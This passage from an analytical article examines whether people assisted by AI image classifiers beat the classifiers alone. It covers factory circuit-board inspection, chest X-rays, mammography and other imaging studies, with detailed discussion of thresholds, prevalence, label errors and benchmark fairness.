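The radiologists' results depend much more on the metric. On average, those with heatmaps found 6.3 of the 7 X-rays with lesions, while the AI found 5. But they raised about 9.8 false alarms on the 43 X-rays without lesions, compared with the AI's 3. Altogether, they made about 10.5 mistakes in 50 X-rays, while the AI made 5.

Radiologists with heatmaps still beat the AI on balanced accuracy because lesions are rare in the test set. With 7 lesions and 43 healthy X-rays, one lesion counts as much as 6.1 healthy X-rays. Compared with the AI, these radiologists found 1.3 more lesions and raised 6.8 more false alarms, or about 5.1 per additional lesion. This is below 6.1, so their balanced accuracy was higher. Radiologists with only the score found as many lesions as those with heatmaps but raised 13.8 false alarms. That was 8.1 more than the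 AI per additional lesion, so their balanced accuracy was lower than the AI's. Both groups did far worse than the AI on raw accuracy, which counts a false alarm as much as a missed lesion.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the high detection rate to caution, since missing a lesion is more serious than sending a healthy patient for a CT scan. This is a sensible reason to accept false alarms. A clinic that considered one detected lesion worth ten false alarms would prefer even the score-only radiologists to the algorithm at its chosen cutoff. But the clinic could also change the cutoff so that the algorithm found more lesions.

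Because d′ does not depend on the threshold, it allows a comparison of the radiologists and the algorithm even though their thresholds differed. Calculated from the average rates, d′ is about 2.0 for the AI, 2.1 for radiologists with heatmaps and 1.8 for those with only the score. By this measure, the radiologists with heatmaps distinguished the two kinds of X-ray about as well as the AI but needed less evidence to suspect a lesion. Under the bell-curve model, the AI could have reached a balanced accuracy of about 85% with a better cutoff, slightly above the radiologists' 83.8%. This is a rough estimate from seven X-rays with lesions, and averaging people with different thresholds tends to understate their d′. For the circuit boards, the same calculation gives about 4.1 for workers with heatmaps and 3.6 for the AI, so a different threshold alone cannot explain the workers' lead.

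The share of diseased cases matters too. Lesions appeared on 14% of the X-rays in the study, but lung nodules appear on only about one in 500 chest X-rays, according to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues. At that rate, 20 of 10,000 X-rays would show a nodule. If the radiologists and the AI kept the same error rates, radiologists with heatmaps would find about four more nodules than the AI and raise about 1,600 more false alarms, or about 400 for each additional nodule. Radiologists would probably flag fewer images if lesions were that rare, so the real difference should be smaller, but the study's ratio of five extra false alarms per additional lesion found would not carry over to routine screening.

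Factory workers with heatmaps followed the AI's correct outputs more often and its wrong ones less often. Radiologists with heatmaps followed both more often. Their overrides of correct outputs fell from 27.6% to 17.9%, but their overrides of wrong outputs also fell, from 57.7% to 50.8%. The heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists more inclined to agree with the AI, without making them better at recognising its errors.

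One possible reason is that a heatmap is easier to check on a circuit board than on a chest X-ray. Faultless boards of one type look alike, and the workers had a picture of one beside the board they were judging. Healthy chests differ between patients. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the network found something relevant, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion or ordinary anatomy. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation because they also differed in their participants, classifiers and task difficulty.

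### The same circuit boards without expertise

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task in July 2021 with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They chose the circuit boards over the X-rays because laypeople can compare a board with a reference picture. This experiment did include an unassisted group, which saw only the board and the reference picture. Participants received $5 and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for finding defects.

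| | Participants | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 142 | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score only | 151 | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and heatmap | 137 | 87.6% | 77.7% |
| AI alone | – | 95.6% | 92.9% |

With an AI heatmap, these participants scored 15 points higher than people without AI, which is a clear case of augmentation. They still scored eight points lower than the AI alone.

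The online participants fell short because they overruled too many of the AI's correct outputs. Those with heatmaps corrected 79.1% of its errors, not far below the 86.4% corrected by factory workers who saw only the score. But they overruled 4.8% of its correct outputs, more than twice their break-even rate of 2.0%. Factory workers with heatmaps saw the same information and overruled only 1.4%. Experience with the boards probably accounts for much of this difference, though the online participants also worked under different conditions and for different pay.

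The other two experiments had no unassisted groups, and the online results cannot replace them. Experienced workers would presumably have beaten 72.4% without AI, but nobody measured by how much. The missing comparison is a more serious problem for the radiologists, who overruled so many of the AI's outputs that they may have relied mostly on their own reading. The AI may have helped them little or even made them worse.

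### How firm the comparison with the algorithm is

The workers made 9,600 judgements and the radiologists 5,650, but everyone in each experiment judged the same images. Adding participants makes the average human score more precise but adds no information about the algorithm. The algorithm detected 26 of 28 defective boards (95% confidence interval about 77% to 98%) and 5 of 7 X-rays with lesions (about 36% to 92%).

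A single image could have reversed either result. If the AI had detected one more defective board, its balanced accuracy would have been 97.3%, above the 96.3% of the workers with heatmaps. In the radiology experiment, one more detected lesion would have raised the AI's balanced accuracy from 82.2% to 89.4%, above the radiologists' 83.8%. The people and the AI judged the same images, so an unusually easy or hard set would have affected both to some extent. But the useful override rates are also based on only five AI errors per experiment. The factory workers corrected nearly all of theirs, but five different errors might have been harder to spot.

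The factory result also depends on the exclusion of one worker. Under a preset rule, Senoner and colleagues excluded anyone whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their group's average, which removed one worker from the heatmap group. Their supplement shows that including this worker reduces the heatmap's benefit from 7.65 to 6.25 points. This implies an average balanced accuracy of about 94.9% for the group, below the AI's 95.6%. The same calculation suggests that the worker found only 8 of the 28 defects. Including this worker would lower the group's detection rate to about 90.6%, also below the AI's, but its raw accuracy would still be slightly above the AI's, at about 97.9%.

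Excluding such a worker is reasonable in a test of whether heatmaps help people who take the task seriously. A factory that wants to know whether its inspectors will outperform the algorithm has less reason to exclude him or her, because an inattentive inspector lets real defects through. Even with this worker included, 19 of the 27 people in the heatmap group beat the AI. The evidence is therefore stronger that most workers with heatmaps beat the algorithm on these images than that the group beat it on average. Senoner and Feuerriegel did not make this distinction in *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article, where they wrote that workers with explanations outperformed the AI system alone. Senoner was by then the chief executive of EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers.

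The evidence that heatmaps improved decisions is stronger than the evidence that the teams beat the algorithm. Participants were randomly assigned, so the heatmaps probably caused the difference between the two groups. In the factory, the difference in balanced accuracy stayed statistically significant under every combination of exclusion rules that Senoner and colleagues tried, while in radiology it lost significance under one of them. The experiments were not designed to test whether the teams beat the algorithm, which they did by 0.7 and 1.6 points. The statistical tests compare the groups with each other, and the algorithm's score appears only as a line on the chart.

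The factory data are also more than five years old and involve a fairly simple classifier trained on 200 photographs. If workers with heatmaps overrode a better classifier at the same rates, they would stop improving on it once its raw accuracy passed about 98.6%. The classifier in the experiment was 97.5% accurate, so three fewer errors in 200 boards would have put it ahead of the assisted workers.

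## When is a reported accuracy figure a fair benchmark?

A standalone accuracy figure is a fair benchmark for a team if the AI and the team judged the same cases with comparable information and were scored by the same metric against the same reference answers. The AI's threshold must also have been set beforehand. The circuit-board and X-ray experiments met most of these conditions, but many comparisons do not. A single mismatch can easily create a larger gap than the 0.7 and 1.6 points by which the teams in those experiments beat their algorithms.

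The choice of test cases alone can make a reported accuracy figure an unfair benchmark. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that marks defects in photographs of factory products. Its accuracy is reported as F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly defective. For wall plugs, the program scored 79% on one test set and 26% on another from the same collection. Roming and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler defects in the second set. An inspector who scored 60% on the second set would be far better than the program, but would look worse if compared with the program's 79% on the first.

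The metric also has to fit the decision. In *FLASH*, Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026) tested the same program and got an F1 of 84% for detecting whether an image contained a defect, but only 52% for identifying which pixels were defective. Inspectors who approve or reject whole products need the first figure. Even two metrics applied to the same decisions can produce different winners, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

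### Comparing a team with the whole ROC curve

An AI's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, so a team can look better or worse than the AI even when both are equally good at telling the cases apart. A mammography study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows this problem in a comparison of AI with unassisted readers. The researchers ran a commercial AI on test sets that 552 readers in the UK's screening programme had already judged. At the developer's suggested threshold, the AI had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89%, while the readers had 90% and 76%. The readers missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, so which looked better depended on the measure used.

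The researchers then moved the AI's threshold. When its specificity matched the readers' 76%, its sensitivity was 91%, and when its sensitivity matched their 90%, its specificity was 77%. The readers' average was therefore almost exactly on the AI's ROC curve, so most of the apparent difference came from the threshold.

A team can be compared with the AI in the same way, by setting the AI's threshold so that its specificity equals the team's and then comparing their sensitivities. If the team's sensitivity is higher, its point lies above the AI's ROC curve, and no threshold would let the AI alone match the team on both measures. If the AI's sensitivity is higher, the AI alone could catch more defects without raising more false alarms.

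In the invented factory, the classifier catches 8 defective boards and wrongly rejects 9 sound ones. Suppose a team catches 9 defective boards and wrongly rejects 22 sound ones. At a more lenient threshold, the classifier also catches 9 defective boards but wrongly rejects only 18 sound ones. Even if the factory would accept 13 more false rejections to catch one more defect, it would do better to change the threshold than to add the inspector. A team that caught 9 defective boards and wrongly rejected 12 sound ones would have improved on the classifier at either threshold.

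When a study gives only one operating point for the AI, the comparison is clear only if the team is better on both sensitivity and specificity or worse on both. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%. Pairs of radiologists who saw its output flagged 78% with a specificity of 85%, counting an exam as flagged if either radiologist flagged it. Balanced accuracy was about 82% for the AI and 81% for the assisted pairs. Because these results cover only one AI threshold, we can't tell from them whether the AI could have found 78% of the cancers with fewer false alarms than the radiologists raised.

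### Who sets the threshold, and on which cases

Choosing a threshold using the test labels overstates how well the AI would perform in use. Das and colleagues fitted each of five defect detectors once and varied only the images used to set its threshold. The PatchCore detector reached an image-level F1 of 82.5% when the threshold was set on the real defects in the test set. When it was set on three kinds of artificial defect instead, PatchCore reached 74.6%, 67.5% and 43.0%. A team with an F1 of 78% would score below PatchCore with the first threshold and above it with the other three.

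A factory starting a new product has no real defects to tune on, so it cannot obtain the first figure. Some published results still depend on such tuning. *SuperAD* (2025), the predecessor of SuperADD, adjusted the threshold on labelled test images to get the best F1. Roming and colleagues replaced that step with a rule that needs no defects. They hold back an eighth of the defect-free training images, find the 95th percentile of those images' anomaly scores, and multiply it by 1.3 to 1.5 to set the threshold.

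Choosing a matching threshold from the AI's ROC curve has a milder form of the same weakness, because the curve is calculated from the test set's correct answers. This gives the AI only a small advantage when there are many cases, but when only a handful are diseased, it is safer to set the threshold on a separate set, as Senoner and colleagues did for the X-rays.

### Rare defects and rare cancers

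Test sets usually contain a far higher share of defects or cancers than daily work, because a set with the natural share would need thousands of cases to include enough of them. The table shows the results for the invented classifier, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, when it checks 10,000 boards. In the first column, 14% of the boards are defective, as in the Siemens test set, and in the second, 1% are.

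| | 14% defective | 1% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boards | 1,400 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,120 | 80 |
| False alarms | 860 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 57% | 7.5% |
| Raw accuracy | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| Raw accuracy of passing every board | 86% | 99% |

More than half of the alarms are true when 14% of items are defective, but only about one in 13 is true when 1% are. The same classifier has a balanced accuracy of 85% in both cases, and its raw accuracy barely changes. Precision and F1 measured on a test set enriched with defects therefore do not predict precision and F1 on a production line, either for the AI alone or for the human-AI team.

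If only the share of defects changes, a classifier with a fixed threshold keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but people generally do not. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

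Radiologists show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra mammograms into the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, raising the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than six of its members did when they read a set with many cancers in a laboratory.

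Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared two sets of decisions on the same mammograms. In the original screening, after discussion between two radiologists, sensitivity was 61% and specificity was 98%. In the reader study, where half the women had cancer, radiologists without AI had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to suspect one. But the study also used different radiologists, who lacked the biopsy histories and reported symptoms available in the original screening.

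When the study readers saw the AI's output, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold at 40, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening. The AI therefore moved the readers part of the way back to how radiologists already perform in daily work, so their 19-point gain in specificity does not predict a similar gain in a clinic. Chen's team had to lower the same product's threshold to 2.91 to match the readers' specificity on test sets in which 29% of the breasts had cancer. The software versions may have differed, but such a large change suggests that readers flag much more freely when cancers are common.

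### Where the correct answers come from

A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but doctors rarely take one from a woman who seems healthy, so researchers wait to see whether she is diagnosed later. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if the regional registry recorded a diagnosis within two years of the mammogram. A longer wait adds cancers that were small or invisible at screening, which lowers the measured sensitivity of both readers and AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues say this is why Swedish sensitivity figures look low beside an American minimum standard of 75%, which assumes one year of follow-up. If a woman's cancer isn't diagnosed within the follow-up period, she is counted as healthy, and a reader or AI that spotted the cancer is recorded as raising a false alarm.

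Many X-ray findings have no biopsy to confirm them, so accuracy is measured against the majority opinion of a panel of radiologists. A panel is usually more reliable than one reader, but when the majority is wrong, a person or an AI that gives the right answer is scored as wrong.

Having radiologists label a large training set is expensive, so programs extract labels from the text of old radiology reports, which may omit a finding or word it ambiguously. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had been labelled this way. Across ten findings, one network had an average AUC of 0.829 on new NIH images and 0.893 on images from Vietnam, where five radiologists had agreed on the labels. Networks normally do worse at an unfamiliar hospital.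 Chapagai and colleagues consider the improvement consistent with cleaner labels, which would mean that the score on the NIH images understated the network's ability.

Random label errors put a cap on the measurable score. In a yes/no task, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong and these errors are unrelated to the AI's, an AI with a true accuracy of *a* appears to have

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

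If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, a 99% accurate one scores 94.1%, and a 97% accurate one scores 92.3%. The differences between them shrink by a tenth, but their ranking stays the same.

An AI can score higher than a more accurate AI-assisted team if it learned from labels with the same flaws as the test labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays have wrong labels, and the AI repeats 30 of these mistakes because its training labels contained many like them. It also misjudges 50 of the correctly labelled X-rays. The team makes the same 50 errors but judges all the mislabelled X-rays correctly. Measured against the labels, the AI scores 93% and the team 90%, even though the team judges 95% of the X-rays correctly and the AI no more than 92%.

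| | Truly correct | Scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 920 | 930 |
| Assisted team | 950 | 900 |

The team is three percentage points better than the AI and appears to be three points worse.

Factory labels can be wrong as well. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on photographs of small metal parts in a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The detectors learned what a good part looks like from images that inspectors had labelled as good. Changing the detector or the image settings did not raise the scores to the level seen on cleaner benchmarks, so the researchers suspected the labels. They selected for expert review every training image labelled as good that at least six detectors flagged as anomalous. They did not let the detectors relabel the images, because that would have added any error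 the detectors shared to the labels.

### Figures from another hospital or another benchmark

A standalone accuracy figure may not apply where the team works if the developer measured it somewhere else. Chapagai and colleagues also tested their networks on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The networks still ranked cases fairly well, with one network's average AUC across eight findings falling from 0.857 to 0.824. But thresholds set on NIH images gave very different sensitivities at Stanford for some findings. The same network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to below 1% (one of 121 cases), although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%, while the second network's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 50% to 70%.

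Almost any radiologist at Stanford would beat the first network at finding fluid in the lungs, but the comparison would be unfair because setting the network's threshold on local cases would probably recover much of the lost sensitivity. In a fair comparison, the AI's operators can adjust the threshold on cases from the new hospital, separate from the test cases, before the AI is compared with the team.

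Other studies also show that accuracy can fall on data from a new source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that F1 fell much more than AUC when networks trained on one collection of X-rays were tested on another. One network that was the best on its original collection had a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9% on another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on software that detects lung nodules in CT scans, cites losses of up to 24% in external tests of medical AI and lists scanners, scanning protocols and patient populations among the differences between sites. Large losses are not inevitable. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) reports that a Thai system kept an AUC of 0.937 on 761 images from a different hospital network.

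In manufacturing, many published figures come from MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. As in the Siemens experiment, detectors train only on defect-free images. The best scores are now nearly perfect. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), for example, reports an image-level AUC of 99.9%. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor because leading detectors often differed by less than one point. The new set covers eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects, some with extremely small defects. MVTec, the company behind both sets, keeps the answers to part of the test data secret and scores entries on its own server.

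Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, ran the same detector on MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2 with its default settings. Its image-level AUC was 99.7% on the first and 63.4% on the second; guessing would give 50%. They trained the detector again on the new products, so the drop reflects harder images rather than unfamiliar ones.

MVTec AD 2 also tests what happens when the lighting changes after training. The table gives pixel-level F1 scores on the secret test images. The SuperADD scores come from Roming and colleagues, and the rest come from *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025).

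| Detector | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL (winner of a 2025 competition) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The newer detectors score far higher, and their scores drop much less when the lighting changes. These scores are a strict measure of how well a detector outlines a defect. A detector can flag a defective product without outlining the damage well, so SuperADD's 57% does not mean that it misses 43% of defective products.

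Changes smaller than a new product range can also affect a detector's accuracy. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points when researchers pasted the objects from MVTec AD onto new backgrounds. Szklarzewski and colleagues trained and tested each detector separately on three groups of photographs of similar metal parts that differed in colour. One detector, CFlow, had an F1 (averaged over good and defective parts) of 0.86 on the first group and 0.17 on the second. The test sets had only about 50 images each, so some of that difference may be chance. Still, to find out whether its inspectors improve on a detector, a manufacturer has to run the detector on its own parts, with its own cameras.

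### What the person knows and the classifier does not

A radiologist in a clinic may know that the patient has had a biopsy or has felt a lump, but most image classifiers receive only the image. An inspector who holds the part can tilt it until a scratch catches the light, while an AI detector may get a single photograph. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) includes photographs of each object from 12 angles under 10 kinds of lighting, whereas the MVTec AD dataset uses one angle and one kind of lighting. If a team with this kind of extra information beats the AI, the information may be the reason, and the person might have done as well without the AI.

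Whether this makes a comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A hospital deciding between assisted radiologists and full automation should let the radiologists use everything they would have in practice, because access to the patient's history is an advantage of keeping them. A researcher who wants to know whether people and classifiers detect different things in an image has to give both the same image and nothing else. The Collab-CXR dataset can serve both purposes because it includes readings made with AI output, with clinical history, with both, and with neither.

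A reader study can also withhold information that readers normally have. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave neither the radiologists nor the AI any earlier mammograms. That treated the two equally, but it probably made the radiologists perform worse than they do at work.

### Checking a claim that a team beat the AI

- Look for the AI's score on the cases the team judged. A figure from the developer's brochure or a public benchmark is no substitute.
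- Check that the metric fits the decision, and work out sensitivity and specificity for both sides if the report gives only one summary number.
- Find out who set the AI's threshold and on which cases.
- If the team is better on one measure and worse on the other, compare it with the AI's ROC curve.
- Recalculate the true and false alarms for the share of defects or disease in daily work, and expect people to flag less often when it is low.
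- Ask where the reference answers came from, and whether the AI learned from labels of the same kind.
- List what the people could see or knew that the AI did not.

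## How often do assisted people match or beat the algorithm in other imaging and inspection studies?

In studies that measure clinicians alone, an AI alone and clinicians with the AI, the assisted clinicians are usually more accurate than the unassisted ones but less accurate than the AI. The same was true of the online participants who inspected circuit boards. In a minority of studies, the assisted clinicians match the AI or beat both the AI and the unassisted clinicians, usually when the clinicians were about as accurate as the AI without assistance.

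### A tie on fractures

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-LLaVA*, asked three doctors to look for fractures in 116 emergency department X-ray examinations, 47 of which showed a fracture. None was a radiologist, and all had less than a year of emergency experience. They read every examination once unaided and once with an AI-written report and a heatmap, three weeks apart. Their accuracy was 88.2% unaided and 94.3% with assistance. The AI alone got 109 of the 116 examinations right, or 94.0%.

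The assisted doctors tied with the AI. They made 328 correct judgements out of 348, and the AI would have made 327 if its answers were counted once for each doctor. Sensitivity was 94.3% for the assisted doctors and 95.7% for the AI, and specificity was 94.2% and 92.8%. Without help, the doctors had missed almost a quarter of the fractures. Assistance also cut their median reading time from 38 to 31 seconds.

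### Clinicians who stated probabilities

In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two published studies in which clinicians gave a probability of disease. One is the Collab-CXR study of chest X-rays, and the other is about melanoma, a skin cancer. Together they provide 8,723 readings in six settings. Each reading gets the score

1 − (p − y)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. A radiologist who gives a diseased patient a probability of 90% scores 0.99, and one who says 60% scores 0.84.

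In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones but lower than the AI. The table gives the differences, with standard errors in brackets. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of the gap between unassisted clinicians and the AI that assistance closed.

| Setting | Readings | Against clinicians alone | Against AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
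| X-ray, separate sessions, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 24% |
| X-ray, separate sessions, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 14% |
| X-ray, second look, no history | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 43% |
| X-ray, second look, with history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 80% |
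| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 68% |

Assisted clinicians did significantly better than unassisted ones in four of the six settings by a one-sided 95% test, but not in the two where radiologists also had the patient's clinical history. They did significantly worse than the AI in all six by the same test, although the shortfall for melanoma without explanations would narrowly fail a stricter two-sided test. Khosravi and Huo call these margins "far larger than their standard errors", which is too strong for shortfalls of 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors. The six settings also come from only two studies, so they are not six independent results.

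Unassisted radiologists came closer to the AI's accuracy when they had the patient's history, perhaps because it contained information the AI did not have. The AI's output then improved their accuracy less. For melanoma, clinicians gained slightly less from the AI with explanations than without them, whereas heatmaps helped in the factory.

The scoring method may account for part of the shortfall. Suppose two dermatologists both choose the right answer for 80 of 100 lesions. One always claims to be certain and scores 0.80, while the other always gives 80% to the preferred answer and scores 0.84. Both would get the same yes/no score, yet the difference of 0.04 is larger than any of the six shortfalls. Training fits an AI's probabilities to thousands of known outcomes, while clinicians seldom have to state their confidence as a number. Some assisted clinicians may therefore have distinguished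 diseased from healthy cases as well as the AI did but scored lower because they were overconfident.

Yes/no scoring can hide improvements too. If a radiologist raises the estimated probability of disease for a diseased patient from 10% to 40% after seeing the AI's output, the radiologist's score on this scale rises from 0.19 to 0.64, but yes/no scoring with a 50% threshold counts both answers as misses.

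### Seven settings with right and wrong answers

These percentages come from Campagner and colleagues' counts of right and wrong decisions in seven clinical settings, including the knee MRI study. In each, the doctors first answered alone, then saw the AI's output and decided again.

| Setting | Judgements | Doctors alone | AI alone | Assisted doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 288 | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% |
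| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 10,580 | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 4,336 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 4,480 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Risk of bleeding, endoscopy | 5,149 | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
| Knee lesions, MRI | 1,548 | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| Heartbeat patterns, ECG | 840 | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% |

In three of the seven settings, the assisted doctors were more accurate than both the AI and the same doctors working alone. In all three, the doctors alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, with or without assistance, though it beat the assisted doctors by only half a point for small-bowel inflammation.

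Doctors' success at resolving disagreements with the AI varied widely. When a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's on a spinal X-ray, the final decision was right in 83 of 97 cases (86%). For colorectal lesions it was right in 69% of disagreements, and for knee lesions in 49%, which is close to chance.

The spinal result is the most impressive but the least secure. It rests on only 12 X-rays, and the study reports 288 judgements, although its seven orthopaedists would have made 84. The totals for the knee and ECG studies also do not match their stated numbers of readers and cases. In the spinal study, the doctors changed 26 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, 10 for the better and 16 for the worse, so a second look at the image must have influenced some decisions, in addition to the AI's output.

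Only the spinal and colorectal studies used a real AI. In the other five, the researchers simulated the AI's answers. They chose which mistakes the simulated AI made, and those may be easier or harder to notice than a trained network's. The colorectal study, with 21 endoscopists, 504 video clips and a real AI, is therefore the best evidence among the seven that a human-AI team can beat both the human and the AI working alone.

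### Mixed results on sensitivity and specificity

Several studies report sensitivity and specificity for all three conditions.

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists judged MRI scans. *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists* is about early stomach tumours. In *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels*, readers looked for fluid around the lungs. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked children's X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

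The table gives sensitivity and then specificity. The last column gives d′, calculated from these averages, for the assisted clinicians and then the AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Assisted clinicians | AI alone | d′, assisted and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures, X-ray | 76.6%, 96.1% | 94.3%, 94.2% | 95.7%, 92.8% | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 79.8%, 51.5% | 89.3%, 56.7% | 92.0%, 72.7% | 1.4, 2.0 |
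| Stomach tumours, endoscopy | 63.8%, 90.1% | 81.7%, 91.5% | 91.4%, 90.3% | 2.3, 2.7 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ultrasound | 77.3%, 91.7% | 89.1%, 92.9% | 96.7%, 91.2% | 2.7, 3.2 |
| Intussusception, X-ray | 49.7%, 77.1% | 47.6%, 93.0% | 81.7%, 81.7% | 1.4, 1.8 |

The brain tumour result is the clearest, since the AI was better on both measures. For stomach tumours and fluid around the lungs, the assisted clinicians raised slightly fewer false alarms than the AI but missed two to three times as many diseased cases. The AI has the higher d′ in both, though averaging slightly understates the readers' d′. The lung AI's figures cover all 465 scans in the study, so they are a fair benchmark only if the readers judged the same scans.

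In a study of intussusception detection, the AI alone found 82% of cases, while radiologists using it found fewer than half. Their sensitivity was two percentage points lower with the AI than without it. They raised far fewer false alarms with the AI, but most of that improvement came from one radiologist, whose specificity without it was only 55%.

The brain tumour study also tested the opposite arrangement, in which radiologists supported the AI. This raised the AI's balanced accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, the best result in the study. The gain is small compared with the AI's confidence interval of 77% to 87%, but it suggests that the radiologists' input was useful, even though they scored far below the AI when they made the final decision themselves.

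### Breast imaging and the AUC

In a 2022 Korean experiment, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, five breast radiologists and five general radiologists read 200 mammograms. Assistance raised the breast radiologists' AUC from 0.813 to 0.884 and the general radiologists' from 0.684 to 0.833, but both groups remained below the AI alone, at 0.915. In a more recent Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, assisted doctors in specialist training also scored below the AI's 0.93, with junior residents reaching 0.86 and senior residents 0.89. Neither resident group's improvement was statistically significant.

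In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists judge 300 cases alone, then again more than two weeks later with an AI called IBUS. They report AUCs of 0.755 for the radiologists alone, 0.788 for the radiologists with assistance and 0.849 for the AI alone.

These AUCs are probably not comparable. An AUC calculated from yes/no answers always equals balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), and the radiologists' AUCs appear to have been calculated this way. With assistance, their sensitivity of 74.0% and specificity of 83.6% average 78.8%, exactly their AUC, and their unassisted figures also match within rounding. An AUC calculated from an AI's full range of probabilities is normally higher for the same ability. Under the bell-curve model, IBUS's AUC of 0.849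 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most about 77%, slightly below that of the assisted radiologists. IBUS found more of the cancers, with a sensitivity of 84.6%, but the AUCs do not establish that it was better overall.

Besides the image, IBUS needs a radiologist's description of the lesion's shape, margin and other features. In the assisted session each reader supplied their own description, so the quality of the AI's advice may have varied from reader to reader.

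### Teams that beat both

Tschandl and colleagues reported in 2020 that clinicians with good AI support diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an experiment by Kiani and colleagues in which 11 pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer on 80 slides. Their accuracy was 89.8% alone and 91.4% with an AI that was 84.2% accurate. The pathologists were already more accurate than the AI without its help, and their gain from using it was not statistically significant for the whole group. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose about fourfold when the AI was right and fell to about a quarter when it was wrong.

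*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) is an exception to the pattern, because its human-AI team beat an AI that was better than the readers alone. Six radiologists assigned 500 mammography cases to BI-RADS categories, the standard grades of suspicion in breast imaging. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category.

| Radiologists | Alone | Assisted | AI alone |
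|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (1–5 years) | 36.5% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Mid-level (6–10 years) | 46.1% | 56.4% | 52.9% |
| Senior (over 10 years) | 51.1% | 55.0% | 52.9% |

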